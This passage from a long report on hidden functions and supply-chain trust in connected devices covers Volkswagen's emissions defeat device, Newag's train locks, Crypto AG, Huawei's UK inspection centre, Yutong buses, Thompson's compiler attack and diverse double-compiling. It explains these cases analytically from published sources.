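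| DJI Romo, 2026 | nearly 7,000 vacuums | data and commands | two automatic patches |

These events are good evidence that one command, file or credential can reach thousands or millions of devices, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could control a fleet for long. CrowdStrike was trying to undo its own mistake, and Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of resisting DJI's attempts to fix it. An intruder who openly drove 7,000 vacuums would have drawn attention quickly, and DJI could have blocked the token or switched off the service.

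An attacker who only wants to break devices needs control only briefly, as the 45-minute attack on Viasat showed. An attacker who only wants to spy may keep control for a long time, because reading data need not disturb the device. Steering a fleet against its owner's wishes is harder, because the misbehaviour is visible and the supplier can usually respond centrally.

The supplier could lose that advantage if the attacker can replace software. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant a program in a Unitree robot that secretly blocks new firmware. The published demonstration only restarted a robot and did not block firmware. If such a program worked across a fleet, the supplier might have to send technicians to every robot.

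None of these remedies helps if the supplier itself is the threat, because it cannot be locked out of its own service. This was one of the US government's concerns in July 2026, when it stopped authorising new models of foreign-made inverters and advanced robots, except those it specifically approves. FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes findings that foreign firms could turn inverters off and that hostile actors could commandeer robots. The findings cite no incident. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that devices already authorised may keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029. Ending the updates sooner would have left flaws in these devices unrepaired, so for now the suppliers keep access to the machines already in use.

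## Functions that manufacturers hid in their own products

The accusations against some suppliers in other industries rest on incidents, unlike the US warnings about foreign inverters and robots. Volkswagen admitted hiding a function in its cars, and internal intelligence histories describe the same practice at Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The Polish train maker Newag denies a similar accusation.

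### Volkswagen

A carmaker needs official approval of a new model's exhaust emissions before selling it. In the approval test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main US test takes about 31 minutes and simulates an 11-mile urban drive. The pattern is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test. Carmakers therefore also know what a car's sensors will register during it.

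Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, explain how Volkswagen's diesel engine software used this knowledge:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. If they were, it assumed that a test might be under way and ran the engine cleanly.
2. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It stored upper and lower limits for this curve, several of which closely followed official tests.
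3. Once the car had strayed outside every stored curve, the software ruled out a test and switched to its settings for ordinary driving.

Volkswagen's software used the test settings until it could rule out an emissions test, because running the road settings during a test would have exposed the company. If it misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the only effect was that the car ran cleanly for longer. With the road settings, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

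Volkswagen had an engineering reason to cheat. One way of cutting nitrogen oxides produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. New York State alleged in a legal complaint, cited by Contag and colleagues, that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

#### How it passed certification

Regulators measured exhaust emissions in the laboratory, where Volkswagen's cars were clean. US rules also required carmakers to disclose any device that altered the emission controls. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, explains in a comparison of US and European rules that manufacturers had to list each device in their application, with a justification and the conditions it sensed (ICCT, 2016). The regulator therefore depended on Volkswagen to disclose the device it was using to cheat.

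General Motors sold cars that detected emissions tests before Volkswagen did. Its Cadillacs sold from 1991 to 1995 treated a running air conditioner as a sign that no test was taking place, because laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine. Despite this precedent, Volkswagen's version went undetected for at least six years and appeared in a dozen models.

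Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, two Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the US limit, the Jetta by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

The explanation took another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator found that updated cars still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

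During the investigation, Volkswagen also made its software more precise at detecting emissions tests. Contag and colleagues found that Passat firmware from December 2014 had an added check for steering wheel movement, because the wheel is not turned when a car is tested on rollers. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that it had also added a steering check to cars already on the road, through a software update that it presented to regulators and customers as an improvement.

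High emissions on the road alone do not prove that a carmaker hid anything. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. According to a University of Michigan article, these manufacturers had not hidden their devices and claimed legal exemptions, some of which are valid. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in engine settings by testing the vehicle. These tests can narrow down the cause of high emissions, but proving that a company meant to deceive the regulator usually requires its code, its documents or a confession.

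#### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues had help from material that car enthusiasts trade online to modify their engines, including firmware and confidential technical documents. Some of the documents described the function that Volkswagen used, under the harmless-sounding name "acoustic condition". One diagram of it is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page manual.

The researchers then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for the same kind of check in other firmware. It ignored variable names and searched for code that compared a journey with an upper and a lower curve, then matched the curves to known emissions tests. It took under two minutes to analyze an average firmware image.

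| Result | Firmware images |
|---|---|
| Successfully analysed | 924 |
| Contained the test-detection function | 406 |
| Had at least one test curve switched on | 333 |
| Function confirmed to change exhaust-gas recirculation settings | 247 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the function affected the engine, but 247 is a minimum, because the automatic check covered only one of several systems that the function could change. The share of cars that cheated can't be calculated from the 406 out of 924 images, because each image is a version of the software that may run on thousands of cars or none. The sample consisted of Volkswagen Group firmware that the researchers could get, mostly from the company's portal for repair shops.

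Some images from as late as October 2016, a year after the confession, still contained matching test curves. This doesn't prove that Volkswagen was still cheating with those cars, because it could have left the check in place and changed what the check triggered.

CurveDiff searched for a known trick, so it would have missed the timer-based function that the same researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. The car had two sets of rules for cleaning a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. One set applied only during the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as an official test. The documentation labelled the two sets "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test, which may have been literally true because a timer does not detect anything.

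#### The supplier they shared

Volkswagen and Fiat both used the EDC17, an engine-control computer from the German supplier Bosch. Bosch wrote the software, and each carmaker set numerical values in it for its own models. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, a carmaker enabled the hidden function by entering particular values. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision.

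Volkswagen knowingly switched on the function in its Bosch computers, whereas the Treck library carried the same accidental flaws to customers who did not know about them. An auditor who found the function in one Bosch computer would have had good reason to examine the others, but would have needed each carmaker's settings to learn whether it was active. In 73 of the 406 images, every test curve was disabled.

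### Newag

In 2017 Newag delivered 11 Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland. When the trains needed a major overhaul in 2021, Newag bid for the work but lost to an independent workshop, SPS. By the following spring, trains that SPS had serviced would not start.

According to Railtarget, a rail news site, SPS tried to tow one of the stranded trains with a working train, which stopped too. Another Impuls failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation contained no mention of one. SPS faced daily penalties for the delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to examine the control software.

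The researchers reported finding conditions in the software that stopped a working train from starting. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* describes one version that locked the train after GPS had placed it at a competitor's workshop for ten days. Rollingstock's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* adds that other trains stopped after a million kilometres, or after 21 November 2022. The researchers also said that an undocumented combination of the driver's controls released the lock. Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* reports that the software passed the lock's status to a device connected to a mobile-network modem.

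If the researchers read the software correctly, an accidental fault is very unlikely. A programming error might prevent a train from starting after it has stood still for ten days, but it would not put the coordinates of rival workshops in the code.

#### Newag's answer

Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), a white paper on events up to December 2023, denies that the company ever installed anything to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. Newag says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that faults would damage its reputation for reliability. This argument about motive is fair but not decisive, because Newag had just lost this maintenance contract.

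Newag blames the workshop and the researchers. It says neither SPS nor the railway had a licence for the control software, so decompiling it (converting the binary into readable code) was illegal. It also accuses SPS of tampering with a train's recorder, which SPS denied. Newag says unauthorised interference could have caused the strange behaviour. It reported the matter to prosecutors in 2022 and to two Polish security agencies in 2023.

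The suggestion that interference caused the faults has since weakened. Woźniak (2024) reports in *Newag admits* that Newag conceded Dragon Sector had not modified the trains' software. This rules out the researchers as the source of the locks, but does not by itself establish who wrote them. Independent experts could probably settle the question by examining the software from an untouched train and Newag's development records.

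Newag says that Poland's competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the dispute a civil matter. After the accusations became public in December 2023, Rollingstock reported that the competition and law-enforcement authorities had taken up the dispute.

Newag also sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) describes claims of defamation and copyright infringement. The hearings opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). No court had by then decided whether Newag wrote the locks, though the proceedings may have progressed since. A copyright ruling would not have to decide that question, because decompiling the software could be unlawful even if everything the researchers found was true.

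### Crypto AG

For decades, governments bought machines from Crypto AG to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. In *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries over its history, but not all of them received weakened machines.

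The main evidence is an internal CIA history and the collected recollections of German intelligence officials. Participants in a successful operation may exaggerate how well it went, but American and German officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity, and former employees confirmed important parts of the story.

A cipher machine of this kind combines a message with a long stream of random-looking characters. The recipient's machine produces the same stream from the same secret key and uses it to recover the message. In the weakened machines, the stream had a hidden regularity that American codebreakers could exploit. The machines still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so customers saw a working product. The machines also did not need to contact anyone, because the eavesdroppers intercepted the encrypted messages by radio, which left no trace on the machines or in the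 customer's network.

Several customers became suspicious anyway:

- Syria complained about its machines in the 1970s. A Crypto AG engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed them without permission, and the Americans noticed that they could no longer read Syrian messages. The company dismissed him in 1977.
- Argentina suspected its machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Crypto AG sent a mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was in on the secret. He said that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler and that the main cipher machine was secure. Argentina kept buying.
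- Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and questioned him for nine months. He could not confess, because nobody had told him who owned the company.

After his release, Bühler spoke publicly about his suspicions, and other former employees came forward. The *Baltimore Sun* described the rigging in 1995. Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia cancelled or suspended contracts around this time, according to the CIA history, but Iran soon resumed buying.

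Proof was hard to get partly because the designers wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them. A customer therefore needed both cryptographers good enough to find the flaw and evidence that it was intentional. Countries with such cryptographers could often build their own machines, while others had to ask Crypto AG, where most employees sincerely believed that the products were sound.

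The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western connections, so they never bought from it and avoided the problem without having proof. Governments that exclude a supplier today without evidence of tampering are making the same choice, and they risk excluding honest companies too.

The Swiss government had better information but was slow to act on it. A parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company. Public confirmation came only in 2020, half a century after the purchase.

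### How this differs from an outsider's attack

Comparing a package with its source, as LiteLLM's developers did, can reveal an outsider's changes, but not a function that the supplier put in the source. A reproducible build would have confirmed only that a Volkswagen was running the software its maker had approved, which included the code that cheated on emissions tests.

Newag's proposals for protecting Polish trains could miss a lock that came from the manufacturer. The company recommended that owners verify the integrity of their control systems once and then seal the service connectors. These steps could reveal tampering by a workshop. But if the manufacturer supplied the reference copy and it contained a lock, the train would pass the check, and the seals would make it harder for anyone else to inspect the system.

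Evidence of a hidden function therefore has to come from outside the approved design. For Volkswagen, it came from driving the cars, and for Newag, from reverse engineering trains after a failure in service. Owners of Crypto AG's machines saw no failure to investigate, so the decisive evidence came from insiders and their records.

A manufacturer has one disadvantage compared with an intruder, because it needs more people to hide a function. Employees have to design the function, document it and keep it working across new models, as Bosch's manuals and Frutiger's repairs illustrate. Any of them may reveal it, and a court can demand their files.

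However, customers and regulators also ask the manufacturer for an explanation, which gives it a chance to reassure them. Volkswagen responded with a recall, and Crypto AG sent its mathematician. Most intruders don't get this chance, though the XZ attacker did.

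## Inspections of suppliers by buyers and governments

Crypto AG's customers mostly had to trust what the company told them about how its machines worked, but some buyers and governments have inspected suppliers' products themselves. In the most thorough published example, a British centre spent a decade inspecting products from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, with access to their source code.

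### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had agreed to it because the British government was concerned about the company's equipment in national phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. According to a UK government review, the intelligence agency GCHQ could veto appointments through this vetting. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported on it each year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

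Huawei owns the centre that inspects its products. Because of this obvious conflict of interest, the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. They found small lapses. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that three reports on low-impact issues reached Huawei before the government or the network operators had formally received them. The board's 2021 report adds that six of nine hardware deliveries were late, and that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's choice of products to inspect. The board was satisfied that the centre still worked independently. The auditors did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

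The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and had 39 staff at the end of that year. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The British cyber agency attributed the increase to better searching and a few badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. The number of flaws found therefore depends partly on how thoroughly inspectors search.

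#### Matching the source to the binary

Reading source code is useful only if the supplier built the deployed binary from that code. The centre first tried to check this in 2011 but could not, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, appears to have supplied it since 2017.

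For about six years, the inspectors could not have shown that they were reading the right code. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. The board withdrew that conclusion two years later, offering "only limited assurance" in its report on 2017–18, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

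Even with the full source code, the centre struggled to reproduce Huawei's binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report describes build machines that still held source code and other files from earlier builds, and compilers that could produce different output from the same source. The centre accepted differences between its binary and Huawei's if it could explain them, a looser standard than a reproducible build, which requires identical binaries. By early 2018 it had met this standard for only one product, used in broadband networks. British operators could not install that version of the product because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

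By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, which gave the board confidence that inspectors had seen the code behind those products. But each match was a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of Huawei's build process. The board pointed out that a match does not show whether the code is well written or secure.

#### Seventy copies of one library

The centre compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations, which connect mobile phones to the network. It looked in particular for OpenSSL, an open-source library that many products use to encrypt traffic. A well-run project keeps one current copy, so that its programmers can repair a flaw in one place. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported these counts:

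| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | from 10 releases | from the same 10 releases |

Huawei had clearly cleaned up the software, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. While customers of the Treck library often did not know they had it, Huawei knew that it used OpenSSL but could not easily have said where all the copies were.

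Removing a problem also took much longer than finding it. Many Huawei circuit boards ran an old operating system from another supplier, in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could compromise the rest. That supplier was about to end normal support for it. Repairs began 18 months after the British cyber agency identified the problem. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and a quarter still needed work a year later.

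#### Why the assurance was limited

The board's "limited assurance" applied to equipment already in Britain. The board thought operators could manage the risks of this equipment because the centre understood its defects fairly well and the government could tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. It lacked this confidence in new products and in Huawei's promise to spend $2 billion improving its software. In its 2021 report, the board credited the company with fixing specific problems but found no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

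The British cyber agency blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. Many kinds of attacker could use the flaws, but network operators' own safeguards made them harder to reach. The agency knew of no case of anyone exploiting the worst flaws found in 2019 in Britain.

Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology, which goes well beyond what the board found. The agency had given its view only of the defects that the centre discovered, and the board warned in the same report that the code the inspectors read might not be the code in the networks. Critics of Huawei could make the opposite mistake by treating hundreds of flaws as evidence of spying.

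Two findings show how hard it is to judge intent from code. In 2019 Huawei repaired some critical flaws in its broadband equipment and, in doing so, added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed a poor repair process and a lack of security awareness, though a suspicious reader might well call the command a backdoor. Huawei also required programmers to copy data in memory using safe functions, which check that the data fits. In places, the code used a safe function's name but redefined it to call the unsafe version. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. If so, they hid it deliberately, but probably to satisfy the rule rather than to give anyone unauthorized access.

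Poor quality also makes sabotage hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. If someone had planted one of the several hundred flaws that the centre reported in 2018, the inspectors could have found it and had it repaired without learning that it was deliberate. The repair would still have protected the networks, which is a good reason to inspect products even when inspection cannot establish intent.

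In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. It acted because the US had tightened sanctions, not because it had found a backdoor. The sanctions meant Huawei would have to replace American components, and the cyber agency doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance about some of the resulting products. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

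### Two buses inside a Norwegian mountain

Few buyers could obtain a supplier's source code or employ 39 vetted specialists to study it. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took a cheaper approach in 2025 and tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers worked inside a mountain, which cut the buses off from outside signals.

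Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the Yutong and VDL buses were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures out. The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and its maker could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so its maker had no such remote access.

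Ruter found a capability but reported no misuse of it. It also said nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). That headline overstates the finding, because Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus over the mobile connection.

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". It told a German newspaper that the unit with the data connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Yutong also said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

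Ruter and Yutong agree that Yutong cannot steer a bus from China. They disagree about whether it can control the power supply remotely, which matters because a bus that loses power stops even if nobody brakes. Ruter's claim is specific and includes details about the SIM card, and Ruter had less reason than Yutong to favour one answer. But its public summary contains no wiring diagrams or test records that outsiders could check. Another laboratory could settle the question by tracing the connection in a bus of the same model and trying to send the bus a harmless command.

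The comparison with VDL is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and European makers, because the Dutch bus was three years older. Sustainable Bus notes that a new Mercedes model also receives over-the-air updates. Movia, a Danish transport company, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian experts considered this a problem for all vehicles with such electronics.

#### What other countries checked

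Several other governments and buyers then looked into Yutong's buses, but they used different methods.

| Country | Basis for the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | test of one bus | Yutong could in theory stop it |
| Britain | assessments by the vehicle approval agency and talks with industry | garages install the updates, not Yutong remotely |
| Denmark | questionnaires and documents | no documented reason to single out Chinese buses |
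| Singapore | manufacturers' assurances, with technical checks under way in January 2026 | no remote commands, according to the manufacturers |

Accounts of when the British inquiry ended conflict. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says it ended on 3 January 2026 and agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible. But in March a British minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Buses*, that officials were still investigating. The minister's answer is better evidence of the timing. The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, reported the outcome on 22 May in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). She said the risk was under control and that the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England received their updates in workshops.

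This does not contradict Ruter, because British buses may have different equipment, and a rule that garages install updates does not show that a bus has no remote channel. An inspector would have to check the bus itself for one.

The Danish review shows how much a supplier's score can depend on the method of inspection. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that the consultancy EY, working for Movia, scored Yutong 100% for documented practice on software updates. EY tested no buses. Volkswagen would probably have scored well in a document review too, because it left its test-detection function out of what it gave regulators. A questionnaire is still useful for finding suppliers with no update policy and for holding the others to their answers later.

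### Radios in solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American specialists who take apart electricity grid equipment had found communication devices not listed in the product documents in some Chinese solar inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Ruter had named the bus it inspected, but the two unnamed people Reuters relied on did not identify the manufacturers. Reuters could not establish how many products the specialists had examined.

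Later that year, the US Federal Highway Administration warned of undocumented mobile radios in some foreign-made inverters and batteries that power roadside equipment. The warning supports the claim that the radios exist, but it doesn't show what they were for. Manufacturers often use one circuit board in several models, so a radio meant for one model may end up unused in another. A supplier may also install a radio for maintenance and fail to list it. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undocumented functions might not have a malicious purpose.

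An undocumented radio in an inverter would be worrying even if it had been installed for a harmless reason, because it could bypass a firewall that the owner had put on the documented connection. An outsider judging the risk would need to know the inverter model, whether the radio had power and a working SIM card, and whether the firmware could pass the radio's messages to the inverter's controls. Other laboratories would also need the model number to repeat the inspection.

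### A backdoor or a mistake in a patient monitor

Two groups examined the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays a hospital patient's vital signs, and largely agreed about what it did. In January 2025, CISA announced that the monitor's firmware contained a backdoor. The firmware contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university with no apparent connection to the product. The monitor sent patient data to that address. It could also download files from there and use them to overwrite its own software without checking where they came from.

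CISA considered whether this was a crude update system but rejected the idea because the monitor neither verified the files nor tracked versions. Researchers at the security company Claroty disagreed, concluding that this was probably an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. They found the same address in the product's manual, which told hospitals to assign that address to their own central monitoring computer. The data would stay on the internal network if a hospital followed the manual, but otherwise the monitor might send it to the university's address.

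The manual is good evidence for Claroty's reading, since a spy would have little reason to print the address in it. It isn't proof, because a careful spy might print the address to have an innocent explanation for it. Under either reading, the advice to hospitals was to disconnect the monitor from the network. American regulators said at the time that they knew of no injuries or deaths linked to the problem.

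#### Weighing the clues

To tell a backdoor from a mistake, inspectors have to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if someone had acted deliberately. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of fixed addresses in firmware are deliberate backdoors and the rest are mistakes. If an inspector finds a feature ten times as common in backdoors as in mistakes, the odds of a backdoor rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the probability is still only about 9%. If the feature is 10,000 times as common in backdoors, the probability rises to about 99%.

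The software in Newag's trains contained the coordinates of rival workshops, which is strong evidence at least that someone meant to lock the trains. A fixed password or a missing check is much weaker evidence, because programmers often introduce both by accident. If a saboteur imitates an ordinary mistake perfectly, as Crypto AG's designers tried to do, the finding is equally likely with or without sabotage, and the probability of sabotage stays at 1%.

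### Supermicro and the missing chip

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* alleged that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 people, most of them anonymous, but nobody has yet been able to show publicly that the allegation is true. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber agency said they had no reason to doubt those of Apple and Amazon.

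Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of its circuit boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. This is evidence against the reported tampering, but testing a sample cannot rule out a rare or targeted alteration. If one board in 1,000 had an extra chip, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Supermicro also chose and paid the inspectors, though Apple and Amazon had strong reasons to examine their own servers and said they had found nothing.

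Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published a longer article that cited more than 50 people and described earlier government investigations. Supermicro rejected that article too. A single altered board, examined by independent laboratories, would prove that the attack happened, but nobody has publicly produced one in the eight years since the original report. That makes a campaign across almost 30 companies hard to believe. A small operation against a few buyers remains possible, because finding clean boards can't rule out altered ones elsewhere.

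### How long a finding lasts

An inspection applies only to the version examined. The British centre aimed to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least every two years. At a hypothetical and modest rate of one update every three months, one evaluation every two years would cover one release in eight. Britain's four operators also used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and Huawei's patches changed so much of the software that the centre had to analyse the code separately for each operator.

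An inspection that finds nothing can therefore be out of date within weeks, as it would have been for the Alldocube tablet that received Keenadu in an update. A central control service can change even faster, and without any update for an inspector to examine.

A finding that a channel exists usually stays valid longer, since removing the channel may require new hardware or a different contract. Ruter is using what it learned to delay signals to its Yutong buses so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. This helps only if Ruter can understand an update in time, and a long delay would also hold back urgent repairs. The Yutong bus is fairly easy to isolate because its critical systems have only one link to the outside. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to have more closely connected systems and to be harder to secure.

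## What reading and testing can establish in principle

The British inspectors spent years trying to match Huawei's binaries to the source code they had read. Even a perfect match would not have checked the compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary. If the compiler secretly adds code, everyone who uses it on the same clean source gets the same altered binary, and the comparison succeeds.

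### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. A compiler can therefore pass on information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's harmless example is a new special character. A programmer writes the character's numeric code into the source once and compiles it. The programmer can then delete the number from the source, because the compiler's binary now contains it and will build it into every later version.

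Thompson did the same with a backdoor. When the altered compiler compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that Thompson knew, and when it compiled a new compiler, it added both alterations to that one too. Thompson could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source, and later compilers would still carry the backdoor with no trace of it in any source code. Thompson added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

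Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that the group noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug, and experimented until the backdoor stopped reproducing. Thompson is not sure they ever realised what it was. For years, people had believed that the group noticed nothing.

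Criminals have used the idea since. According to NYU, a worm identified in 2009 attacked the compiler for the Delphi programming language and inserted code into the applications that the compiler produced. In 2015, developers who had installed a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools unknowingly put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

Source review is still useful despite Thompson's argument, since reading Huawei's source turned up hundreds of real flaws. The attack Thompson describes also works only if the attacker has already gained access to the compiler, and if the altered compiler can still recognise its target programs after years of rewriting. But a buyer who has read only the source can't rule this attack out.

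### Diverse double-compiling

The standard answer uses a second compiler to check the first. The programmer Henry Spencer had the idea, and Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail. For a compiler that was compiled with itself, it goes like this:

1. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of different origin.
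2. This produces a new compiler. Its binary differs from the suspect one, because a different compiler made it, but it should behave the same way because it comes from the same source.
3. The defender uses this new compiler to compile the same source again.
4. If the suspect compiler matches its source, the second result will be identical to it, bit for bit.

The last step works because two compilers that behave identically turn the same source into the same binary. If the suspect binary contained a hidden addition, the second result would lack it and the two files would differ. Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one corrupted on purpose.

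The defender still has to trust that the second compiler contains nothing that would interfere with this particular check, though it may have errors or even be malicious in other ways. The defender can choose it after the attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick. The defender also has to trust the computer that runs the check. Wheeler thinks the method could extend to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

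The suspect compiler must also give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Compilers generally do this, but training an AI model twice on the same inputs generally doesn't produce the same weights, so the method has no direct equivalent for weights. A robot maker could use it to check the compiler that builds its braking software, but not the network that recognises pedestrians.

Passing the double-compiling check shows only that a compiler's source accurately describes its binary, so someone still has to read the source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says that double-compiling would not typically detect this kind of addition.

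Jeremiah Orians objected on a mailing list that the method works only with a trusted compiler, or with two that do not share a compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that the dissertation explains how to obtain such compilers. Orians's logic is right, but relying on two compilers being unrelated is a much weaker assumption than trusting one compiler that nobody can check. Unrelated compilers are hard to find, however. When developers used the method on GNU Mes, a small compiler for building other software from scratch, they got identical results on three versions of Linux. But they mainly used different releases of GCC, and the systems shared many other components, so Wheeler considers the added confidence limited.

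Another approach is to shrink the part of a system that people have to take on trust. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how this Linux project traced more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte starting program, small enough for a person to check by hand. LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) rightly adds "almost" to its title. The starting program also needs a processor to run on, and Thompson's argument applies to the processor too.

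### Rice's theorem

Even when source and binary match, a reader still has to work out what the program will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour, such as whether a program ever transmits the user's data, for every possible program. The only exceptions are questions with the same answer for every program.

No checker can determine for every program whether it will transmit data. If such a checker existed, we could wrap any program in a second one that runs the first in isolation and transmits data if and only if the first finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether the first ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

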